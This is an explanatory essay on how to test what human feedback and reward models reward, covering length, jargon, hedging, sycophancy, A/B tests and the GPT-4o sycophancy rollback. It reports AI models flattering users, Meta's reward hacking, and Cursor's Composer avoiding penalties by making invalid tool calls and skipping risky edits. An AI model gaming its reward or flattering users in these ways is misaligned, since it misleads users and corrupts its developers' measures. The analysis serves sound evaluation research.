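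### People still prefer the trained models

Training on biased preferences can still improve a model. In PRISM-X, people's favourite first reply came from the model adapted to their own ratings 31.8% of the time and from the model trained on the whole group's ratings 28.5% of the time. The generic model was the favourite 22.0% of the time, and a model given a description of the participant 17.7%. The ratings were two years old by then, and the advantage was just as clear in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a topic that wasn't in the training data.

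Much of this advantage seems to come from better content, and useful detail seems to have mattered more than flattery. We can estimate each trait's contribution by multiplying its increase after training by its effect on people's ratings, with length held constant. On the 100-point rating scale, specificity adds about 2.2 points, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. These estimates are rough because they assume that the traits caused the higher ratings.

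Participants' behaviour only partly supports their ratings. They said they would pay $0.43 more for a weekly subscription to the personally adapted model than to the generic one, and $0.33 more for the model trained on the whole group. They also wrote more to the personally adapted model than to the generic one, but they did not write more to the group-trained model. Each set of conversations could be as short as two minutes, so participants had little time to tire of flattery or discover that a confident answer was wrong.

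## How can one test what the feedback rewards?

Ratings alone can't confirm that the specific and flattering replies in PRISM-X did better because of those qualities. Testing this requires changing one feature of a reply while keeping the rest the same.

### Why more logged votes don't help

Longer replies may win because something else makes them both longer and better. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case where length has no effect on preferences. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality and the length of a reply, and preferences depend only on quality. A regression that predicts preferences from length and an estimate of quality still gives length a weight of about 0.53. The weight would be zero if the regression used the true quality of every reply, but the estimate is imperfect, so some of the effect of quality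 is attributed to length. Style control has the same weakness, because it adjusts for each model's average strength, not for the quality of each reply.

Users also write their own prompts, so different people judge different kinds of reply. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled replies they receive. A reward model trained on their votes could learn to favour jargon even when a worried parent asks about a rash. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore argue for deliberately varying features of replies, which can also separate features that normally occur together, such as work topics and a formal tone.

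### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual test changes one feature of a reply, holds the content fixed and compares the judgments of the two versions. Holding the content fixed is easier in subjects such as school maths, where an answer is right or wrong. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school maths problems in *One Bias After Another*. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), then expanded the correct one to about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is short or long. Setting a standard like this before the test helps, because almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards.

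Researchers usually have a language model make the edits, with an instruction such as "make it longer, but change nothing else". The model often changes other things anyway. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls a perfect edit of this kind intractable and uses approximations instead.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how a small unrequested change can distort such a test. The researchers added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. A reward model gave one review −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, which wrongly suggested that starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. This third version had no typos and also scored −5.6. Comparing the two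 rewrites correctly shows that the first letter makes no difference.

Rewriting twice works if the rewriter makes the same unrequested changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score equally whether or not the feature is present. When Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than in a comparison of existing long and short replies. They concluded that the "length bias" of reward models may come mainly from the simpler measurement. Someone still has to read a sample of the pairs, because there is no outside standard for a good edit.

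The last steps are to collect verdicts and estimate the effect. Suppose a developer pads 200 replies with sentences that add nothing and shows each user one original beside its padded version, in random places. A reward model scores the same pairs. Users call 20 pairs a tie, and the other 180 come out like this:

| | Reward model prefers padded | Reward model prefers original | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
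| User prefers padded | 90 | 18 | 108 |
| User prefers original | 45 | 27 | 72 |
| Total | 135 | 45 | 180 |

Users chose the padded version 60% of the time, with a margin of error of seven points. In log-odds, the effect is ln(108/72) = 0.41, with a range from 0.11 to 0.70. If the padding neither helps nor harms the reader, Q in the vote equation is zero and 0.41 estimates L, the length term. If the padding wastes the reader's time, Q is negative, and L must be larger than 0.41 to produce the same votes.

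The reward model chose the padded version 75% of the time, 15 points more often than users did. The margin of error for this gap is about eight points, so the reward model probably overstates the users' preference for padding. Its choices also differed from the users' on 63 of the 180 pairs, or 35%, but this figure is harder to interpret because a reward model that chose the padded version in a random 60% of pairs would match the users' overall rate and still differ from them 48% of the time.

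### Does a confident tone hide errors?

In an early experiment, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how accurate people think a reply is. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Paid raters marked the replies for factual errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. Leaving out replies that refused to answer, the shares with a factual error were:

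| Instruction to the model | According to paid raters | According to the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters ranked the three groups in the opposite order to the researchers. The researchers checked only about 60 replies per instruction, so chance could have changed the researchers' order, but it can't explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. Other instructions that made the language simpler or more complex hardly affected how many errors the raters reported.

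The models wrote new replies instead of editing old ones, so this wasn't a clean counterfactual test. The cautious replies tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters also found replies in simple language less assertive, so the experiment didn't fully separate assertiveness from complexity of language. A stricter test would keep the same mistake and change only the words around it, for example by comparing "the treaty dates from 1821" with "I think the treaty dates from 1821".

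Fein and colleagues ran that kind of test on five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to otherwise identical answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was on the correct answer, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared people and reward models on five features:

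- length, or more words without more substance
- structure, such as a list instead of prose
- jargon, or technical terms where plain words would do
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, or many broad statements instead of a few specific ones.

They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The test compared the two rewrites, as in the method of Reber and colleagues.

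Three paid raters judged each pair and explained their choices, and the researchers used the majority verdict. For vagueness, the researchers rated the pairs themselves because the questions required expertise. They compared these verdicts with those of four reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, and three general language models acting as judges.

The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Each human figure is based on about 90 pairs with a clear majority, so its margin of error is eight to ten points, too small to explain either gap. The reward models also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, and their choice differed from the human verdict on more than half of those pairs. They chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but this was no more often than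 people did, and they chose the sycophantic version less often than people did. Across all five features, their choices differed from people's 39.4% of the time.

When a rewrite made the same answer longer, people preferred the shorter version two times out of three. This is surprising because the longer reply won about 65% of the time in the Arena votes. Much of the advantage of longer replies in real votes therefore probably comes from their content. If these raters liked length itself at all, they disliked the extra words more.

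Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs to find the source of the reward models' biases. The replies people chose contained structure and jargon more often than those they rejected, which could explain why the reward models scored such replies higher. The bias towards length is harder to explain this way, because length correlated with people's choices about as weakly in the training pairs as in the edited pairs (−0.09). It may come from the language models that the reward models were built from.

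### Training on edited pairs

Edited pairs can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither reply had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected reply. The reward model then learned to prefer the original chosen reply to the altered rejected one. With 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and the average gap between how often people and reward models chose the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10 points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But the benefit varied between features:

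| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose the altered version (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points, with 95% range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Agreement with people's preferences clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models didn't over-reward structure or sycophancy before training, so training could only move them away from those preferences.

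I think the design of the pairs encourages this. The altered reply is always the rejected one, so the reward model learns to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. Other researchers instead train on ties, which are pairs whose replies differ in a feature that shouldn't matter and where neither reply is labeled as better. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects the ties that most reduce a reward model's reliance on the feature. But a tie would be the wrong label for structure, which people preferred in about nine pairs out of ten, and for padding, which they disliked. The safest label is whatever people choose when they see the edited pair, although collecting their choices costs more than generating labels automatically.

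In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared training on edited pairs with a method that needs less computation. Training five reward models further on a mix of edited and ordinary pairs raised their average accuracy on a test designed to expose such biases from 52.5% to 54.5%, though one of the five got slightly worse. Adjusting only the last step, which turns a reward model's internal state into a score, raised average accuracy to 60.8%. The researchers developed this second method themselves, so they may have tuned it more carefully. It still depends on edited replies, which show how the internal state changes when a reply gets longer. To exclude the effects of the rewriter's own habits, the researchers separately estimate the changes that all rewrites share.

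### What a mechanical correction fixes and leaves

Fein and colleagues corrected their five reward models in a similar way. They averaged each model's internal state over long solutions and over short ones, took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length, and removed the component along that direction before calculating the score.

An older reward model, based on the language model DeBERTa, favoured long solutions. Several newer ones were less likely to choose a correct solution over a wrong one when the correct one was long. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove a preference for length, and seem to have gone too far. The correction narrowed the gap for both the older and the newer models. On a broader set of replies, it reduced the correlation between the DeBERTa model's scores and length from 0.61 to 0.07.

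The same method reduced the penalty for hedging and, for three of the models, a preference for answers in certain positions in a list of options. The corrections lowered average accuracy on a general test by at most about one point (from 70.1% to 69.3%).

This method did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. The researchers also could not use this method to remove a weak tendency to reward text that resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlation between this resemblance and the scores was about 0.1 on average, but 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model.

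Lamparth and colleagues showed that removing one bias can strengthen another, so other features need new counterfactual tests even after a successful correction.

### Can a reply get longer without saying more?

One example in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* lengthens a sentence about how regular exercise helps the heart and muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds mentions of jogging, cycling and the stress hormone cortisol, along with a recommendation to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. Some readers would find this new information useful. An editor who lengthens a text without adding information has to repeat things, which is also a fault.

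So there may be no such thing as the effect of length alone. A developer can test several kinds of lengthening, such as repetition, examples, background and warnings, and report the results separately. If people like examples and dislike repetition, a single correction for length will be wrong for both. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that two methods of removing length bias from reward models more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer reply.

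Rewriting twice doesn't solve this problem. Models tend to add facts when they lengthen a reply and drop facts when they shorten one, so the unrequested changes probably differ between the two directions. Both versions also end up in the rewriter's style, and people may react differently to length in another writer's text.

Seeing two nearly identical replies side by side also draws attention to whatever differs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that this affected their raters. *DynaCF* (2026) uses a design for reward models that could avoid the problem with people too. It edits only the preferred reply, keeps the rejected one unchanged, and measures how much the score gap changes and whether the preference reverses. With people, half of the voters would compare the original reply with a rival, and the other half would compare the edited reply with the same rival.

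Testing each version against a rival takes more votes than comparing the two versions directly. Suppose the original beats the rival 55% of the time and the padded version beats it 61% of the time, with 500 votes on each. The six-point difference could still be chance, because its margin of error is also about six points. If the same 1,000 people compared the two versions directly, the padded one would win about 56% of the time, with a margin of error of three points.

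Finally, paid raters may not react to edited text as users do. The raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had to justify each choice in writing, which probably made them notice padding that a hurried user would skim over. People also weigh length differently. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants who more often asked for shorter replies in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. An average from one group of raters may therefore be wrong for a product whose users have different habits. A developer could check whether the effect is similar by repeating a small part of the test with consenting users.

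### Simple checks on live feedback

Other checks need little or no editing. Swapping the order of two replies, as *PARIKSHA* did, is a counterfactual test of position bias. A user who sees the pair twice may remember their first choice. If many users click on the same suggested question, a site could avoid this problem by showing the two orders to different users.

A site can also show two identical replies. They don't differ in quality or length, so any consistent preference must come from position or habit. Suppose that in 1,000 such comparisons, 700 users click "tie", 180 choose the left reply and 120 choose the right. The left reply wins 60% of the decisive votes, with a margin of error of about six points. This may overstate position bias in ordinary comparisons, if people fall back on position only when they see no difference. Users may also think the site is broken, so a developer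 can't do this often.

The third check pairs a normal reply with a plainly worse one. For the worse one, Hosking and colleagues used a reply that the same model had written to a different prompt, and their paid raters scored it lower over 97% of the time. A random clicker would do so half the time, so at most about 6% of those judgments were random.

On a live site, this check can also show how many voters click at random and how many always press the same button. Suppose the worse reply wins 10% of votes when it is on the left and 2% when it is on the right. If nobody always presses the right-hand button, the 2% comes from random clickers. They choose the worse reply half the time, so they make up 4% of voters. The other 8 percentage points on the left come from people who always press the left-hand button.

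A voter can pass this check at a glance, so passing it doesn't show that they would notice a factual error. A harder version would pair a correct reply with a copy in which one important figure is wrong. The share of people who choose the wrong copy would show how often errors get past users. But this gives false information to someone who asked a real question, so the site would have to point out the error immediately after the vote.

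A mismatched reply can also distort more detailed ratings. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, raters reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched replies, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false. Once raters had decided that a reply was bad, they seem to have marked it down for everything else. If a site asks users to rate accuracy and relevance separately, the two scores will probably influence each other.

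## What can held-out traffic show?

Counterfactual tests examine one feature of a reply at a time, but a new version of a model usually differs from the old one in many ways at once. To find out whether users are better off with it, a developer needs some users or conversations that the change hasn't touched. Held-out traffic is a randomly chosen share that the developer sets aside for such checks. The name covers three practices, which are good for different things:

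| What the developer does | What this can reveal | What it can't reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps some users on the old model | Whether ratings would have changed anyway, for example because users became pickier | A bias in the feedback used to compare the models |
| Keeps some feedback out of training and tests the reward model on it | Whether the reward model learned accidents of its training data | A bias that appears in both sets of feedback |
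| Asks randomly chosen users for a rating | Whether people who volunteer ratings differ from those who stay silent | Leniency, or any other bias that most users share |

### Why held-out feedback can confirm a bias

A reward model may pick up a quirk of its training data, such as one talkative user's fondness for a phrase. Testing it on votes it hasn't seen will reveal this, because the quirk is unlikely to recur in them. A length bias will recur in those votes, so the test won't reveal it.

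Suppose the longer reply is better in half of the pairs and worse in the other half. Users choose the longer reply 80% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. A reward model that always picks the better reply agrees with 80% of the votes in the first half and 40% in the second, or 60% overall. One that always picks the longer reply agrees with 80% and 60%, or 70% overall. The developer would keep the second model, and a larger test set would only make them more confident in this choice. If experts judged the same pairs and were always right, the first model would score 100% and the second 50%.

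Held-out feedback also concerns replies that existing models have written, so it can't show how users would react to the new replies that training produces. It is still an easy way to discard weak candidates. Cursor used a held-out test set this way when developing its router, which decides how to handle each request. It then tested the surviving versions on live traffic to measure satisfaction and actual cost.

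### Asking the users who stay silent

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's voluntary ratings are thumbs-up. The company then asks 1,000 randomly chosen users about their latest conversation, 600 answer, and 390 of those (65%) are satisfied. The ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users is 4 to 1 in the voluntary ratings and 1.86 to 1 in the survey. If the 600 who answered are typical, satisfied users are about 2.2 times as likely as dissatisfied ones to leave a rating without being asked.

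The other 400 may differ from the 600. If all of them were dissatisfied, 39% of the 1,000 would be satisfied, and if all of them were satisfied, 79% would be. With a response rate of 16%, as in the Samsung survey, the range would be 10% to 94%. Inviting people at random therefore helps only if most of them accept.

Surveys of enthusiasts are even harder to interpret. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a survey sent to about 200 of the most active users who had a new model for Microsoft's coding assistant. Of the 25 who replied, three had noticed an improvement and 22 had noticed no difference. The respondents knew they were in an experiment, and anyone who had stopped using the assistant because of its suggestions was unlikely to be among the most active users.

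### How a live experiment works

In a live experiment, or A/B test, a developer randomly gives some users the new model and others the old one, then compares the two groups over the same period. Zhang, Bui and colleagues (*Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents*, 2026) ran a 54-day A/B test on a Google Labs tool that designs app and web screens. They tested an added step that proposes three visual directions and picks one at random, so that similar requests don't always produce the same look.

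The software assigned each user to one of 1,000 groups based on their ID. After four days at 1% per condition, 100 groups had the new step and 100 didn't. The same ID always went to the same group, so a user stayed in the same condition on every visit.

Assigning each message to a model separately would produce more data points, but it would mix the models within a conversation. If the old model wrote the first four replies and the new one wrote the fifth, a thumbs-up at the end could reflect either. Researchers also couldn't tell which model made someone come back the next day.

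The two groups have to be compared over the same period because other things change too. Halfway through its experiment, Google upgraded the model that both groups used. Among users without the new step, thumbs-down ratings fell from 0.270 to 0.171 per 1,000 screens between the stable periods before and after the upgrade. A developer who had given everyone the new step at the same time as the upgrade, then compared the two periods, might have credited the step with a 37% fall in thumbs-down ratings.

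The developer should decide which outcomes count before the experiment starts, because checking more outcomes makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. With 12 independent outcomes and no real effect on any of them, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The Copilot team chose its targets in advance, along with "guardrail" outcomes that mustn't get worse, but it reported 12 outcomes per experiment and tried 24 candidate models. The final version reduced dismissed suggestions by 10%, a result that passes the usual test but not a stricter one that allows for 12 outcomes. The team also warns that it chose the winners using the same experiments that supplied the reported effects, which tends to exaggerate those effects. Running the winner again on new users would give a fairer estimate.

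### How many ratings does it take?

To compare the share of thumbs-up between two groups, a developer needs roughly

ratings per group = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the current share and d is the smallest change worth detecting. The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. To detect a rise from 80% to 81%, each group needs 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01² = 25,600 ratings. If users rate 2% of replies, that means 1.28 million replies per group. Detecting a rise of half a point would take four times as many.

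This assumes that every rating comes from a different person. If each rater leaves four ratings, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, each group needs 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as many ratings, or about 48,600.

Even a large product can collect too few ratings to show whether a change reduced thumbs-down. The Google experiment covered 3.39 million tasks but collected only 6,112 voluntary ratings. Users with the new step left 366 thumbs-down, and the others left 430. The rate per 1,000 screens was 14.6% lower with the new step, but the margin of error runs from 32.8% lower to 3.5% higher.

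Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but each user still decides whether to rate. If a warmer model encourages satisfied users to rate more often, its share of thumbs-up will rise even if no more users are satisfied. Collecting more ratings this way won't solve the problem, but asking a random sample of users in both groups for ratings would help detect it.

### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

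OpenAI tested the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in a live experiment, and the users in it liked the new version. In its detailed account, OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself.

One change was the reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered it useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory also made it worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't estimate how much each change had contributed.

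Offline tests, which use prepared prompts instead of live conversations, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The live experiment measured thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees who said that users in the experiment preferred the sycophantic update's replies and were more likely to return daily when they had it.

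The warning came from people who had spent time talking to the model. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company put the favourable numbers ahead of the testers' doubts.

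OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery, and by Sunday the company knew it had a problem. Late that night, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The company promised several changes:

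- It would treat problems with personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release, even when live experiments looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and add tests for sycophancy.
- It would sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### Why the live experiment didn't help

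Random assignment gives a fair estimate of how an update affects the chosen outcome, but even a well-run experiment doesn't remove bias in the outcome itself.

Suppose an update makes replies worse, which lowers the log-odds of a thumbs-up by 0.1, but also adds flattery, which raises them by 0.3. The net increase of 0.2 would raise the share of thumbs-up from 80% to 83%. With a million ratings, the company could be almost certain that users approve more often, even though the replies have got worse. Han and colleagues found something similar at Meta, where live users left more hearts, as the reward model had predicted, even for the version with obvious reward hacking.

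If the old model was already sycophantic, the control group is biased too. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, including that one. An experiment comparing it with the April version could only measure how much more users liked the April version, not whether either flattered them too much.

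It isn't clear why the test users and the public seemed to disagree. The loudest critics may not have been typical, or people may have enjoyed flattery in a single reply but found it irritating once they saw it everywhere. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help if people tire of flattery, but some may not. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from users who found its replacement cold. About 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o every day.

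### Outcomes other than approval

The most direct solution is to measure the suspected fault. OpenAI did this for sycophancy in GPT-5, using a random sample of replies from early live experiments. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as a reward. If the same kind of scoring produced the live figures, the figures would also leave out any flattery that the scoring missed in training, so people should check some of the replies themselves.

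Acceptance counts can miss problems with suggested code, so a developer can also check how much of the accepted code remains. In one Copilot experiment, programmers accepted about as many suggestions from the new model as from the old ones, but 13% fewer characters of accepted code were still in place 30 seconds later. They also dismissed 12% more suggestions. After the team changed how the editor displayed suggestions, the difference in retained code was small enough to be due to chance. Retained characters are also an imperfect measure, because longer suggestions can increase the total without being better.

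Cursor tracks similar outcomes for Composer, an AI agent that edits code and learns from users' reactions to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours. In a live experiment, edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Replies were also 10% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

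Training on such outcomes can make them unreliable as tests. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed the second problem because they were also monitoring how often Composer edited code, and the rate was falling sharply. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes looking for consistent movement across several measures instead of relying on one.

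Requests for corrections are another useful outcome to measure. In the Google experiment, an automated classifier found them in 37.9% of conversations without the new step and 38.1% with it. The researchers hadn't checked the classifier against human judgments, but the result gave no sign that more varied designs caused more rework. Fewer requests can also mean that users have given up.

Expert review can find faults that nobody thought to count. Copilot's internal testers noticed that the model sometimes wrote the right code but put it one or more lines away from where it belonged. Neither the offline tests nor the live experiments had caught this, so the team put together a small set of test cases to screen new versions for such faults. For a chatbot, reviewers could read randomly chosen conversations from both groups without knowing which model wrote the replies.

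Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update doubled that rate to 0.14%, the average rating would barely change. By the formula above, a developer could detect the increase with about 23,000 users per group if it identified every case correctly. A company of OpenAI's size could run such a test, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

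### Do early results last?

Users may like a change because it is new, and then lose interest. In the Google experiment, corrections seemed to rise in the first nine days, but there was no clear difference over the full 54. Running an experiment for longer helps separate a brief reaction from a lasting one. Some developers also discard the first few days of data.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the experience of specialists from 15 online platforms. Most agreed that effects often change in size over time but rarely reverse. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. But on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily use. If that effect follows a simple exponential curve, a two-week test would detect little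 more than a quarter of it.

Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content. Facebook turned off some of its protections against clickbait for a randomly chosen group of users. They were more active than other users after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube saw the opposite when it demoted videos it classed as trashy. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group. Like clickbait, flattery may increase use at first and reduce it later, though none of these examples comes from a chatbot.

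A long-term holdback keeps a small random group on the old version for months after everyone else gets the new one. It is the most reliable way to find such reversals, but the results get harder to interpret as the new version keeps changing. If a company releases twenty updates in six months, the holdback measures their combined effect and can't show which updates helped.

Companies therefore try to predict long-term effects from short experiments. One common method uses past data to learn how early behaviour, such as messages sent in the first week, relates to a later outcome, such as still being a user after six months. The resulting formula is called a surrogate index. Suppose each extra day of use in the first week is associated with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of staying. If an update adds 0.2 days on average, the index predicts a gain of one percentage point.

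This works only if the early measures capture every route by which the update affects the later outcome, as *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) explains. The relationship between the early measures and the later outcome must also be the same in the new experiment as in the past data, which *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) calls comparability. An update that brings people back through flattery could violate both conditions. The index would treat the additional days of use like any others, even if users later felt misled and left. The first condition also tends to fail for permanent changes, because the new model keeps affecting users after the short experiment ends. In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed a method for such changes and found that it outperformed existing ones in two experiments on the social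 network WeChat, each with more than a million users.

Sigerson and colleagues found that specialists often trust simpler predictions more, such as that an early effect on daily use will continue. They also concluded that a company needs at least a few long experiments to check any prediction. Even a perfect forecast of return visits wouldn't show whether the visits were good for the user.

### Who bears the cost?

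A holdback gives some people worse answers for months if the new model is better. If the new model is worse, the users who try it first are worse off, as some of Facebook's users were for two years. A holdback can be fairly small, because most users are on the new model and supply plenty of data. In the earlier example, the holdback would need about 12,800 ratings instead of 25,600. But when a new model fixes dangerous advice, it is hard to justify keeping anyone on the old one to improve a forecast.

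Developers can also agree in advance when to stop an experiment. The Copilot team ended four of its 24 experiments early, mostly because interim results were clearly bad. Checking results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely, but abandoning a harmless update usually does less damage than leaving a harmful one in place.

Consent is harder to arrange. Few chatbot users will know they are in an experiment, and a general clause in the terms of service doesn't tell them what might change. This matters more for personal advice than for code suggestions. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A company could ask for volunteers and assign them to the old or new model at random. The comparison would be fair for those volunteers, but people who enjoy trying new models may react differently from those who just want answers.
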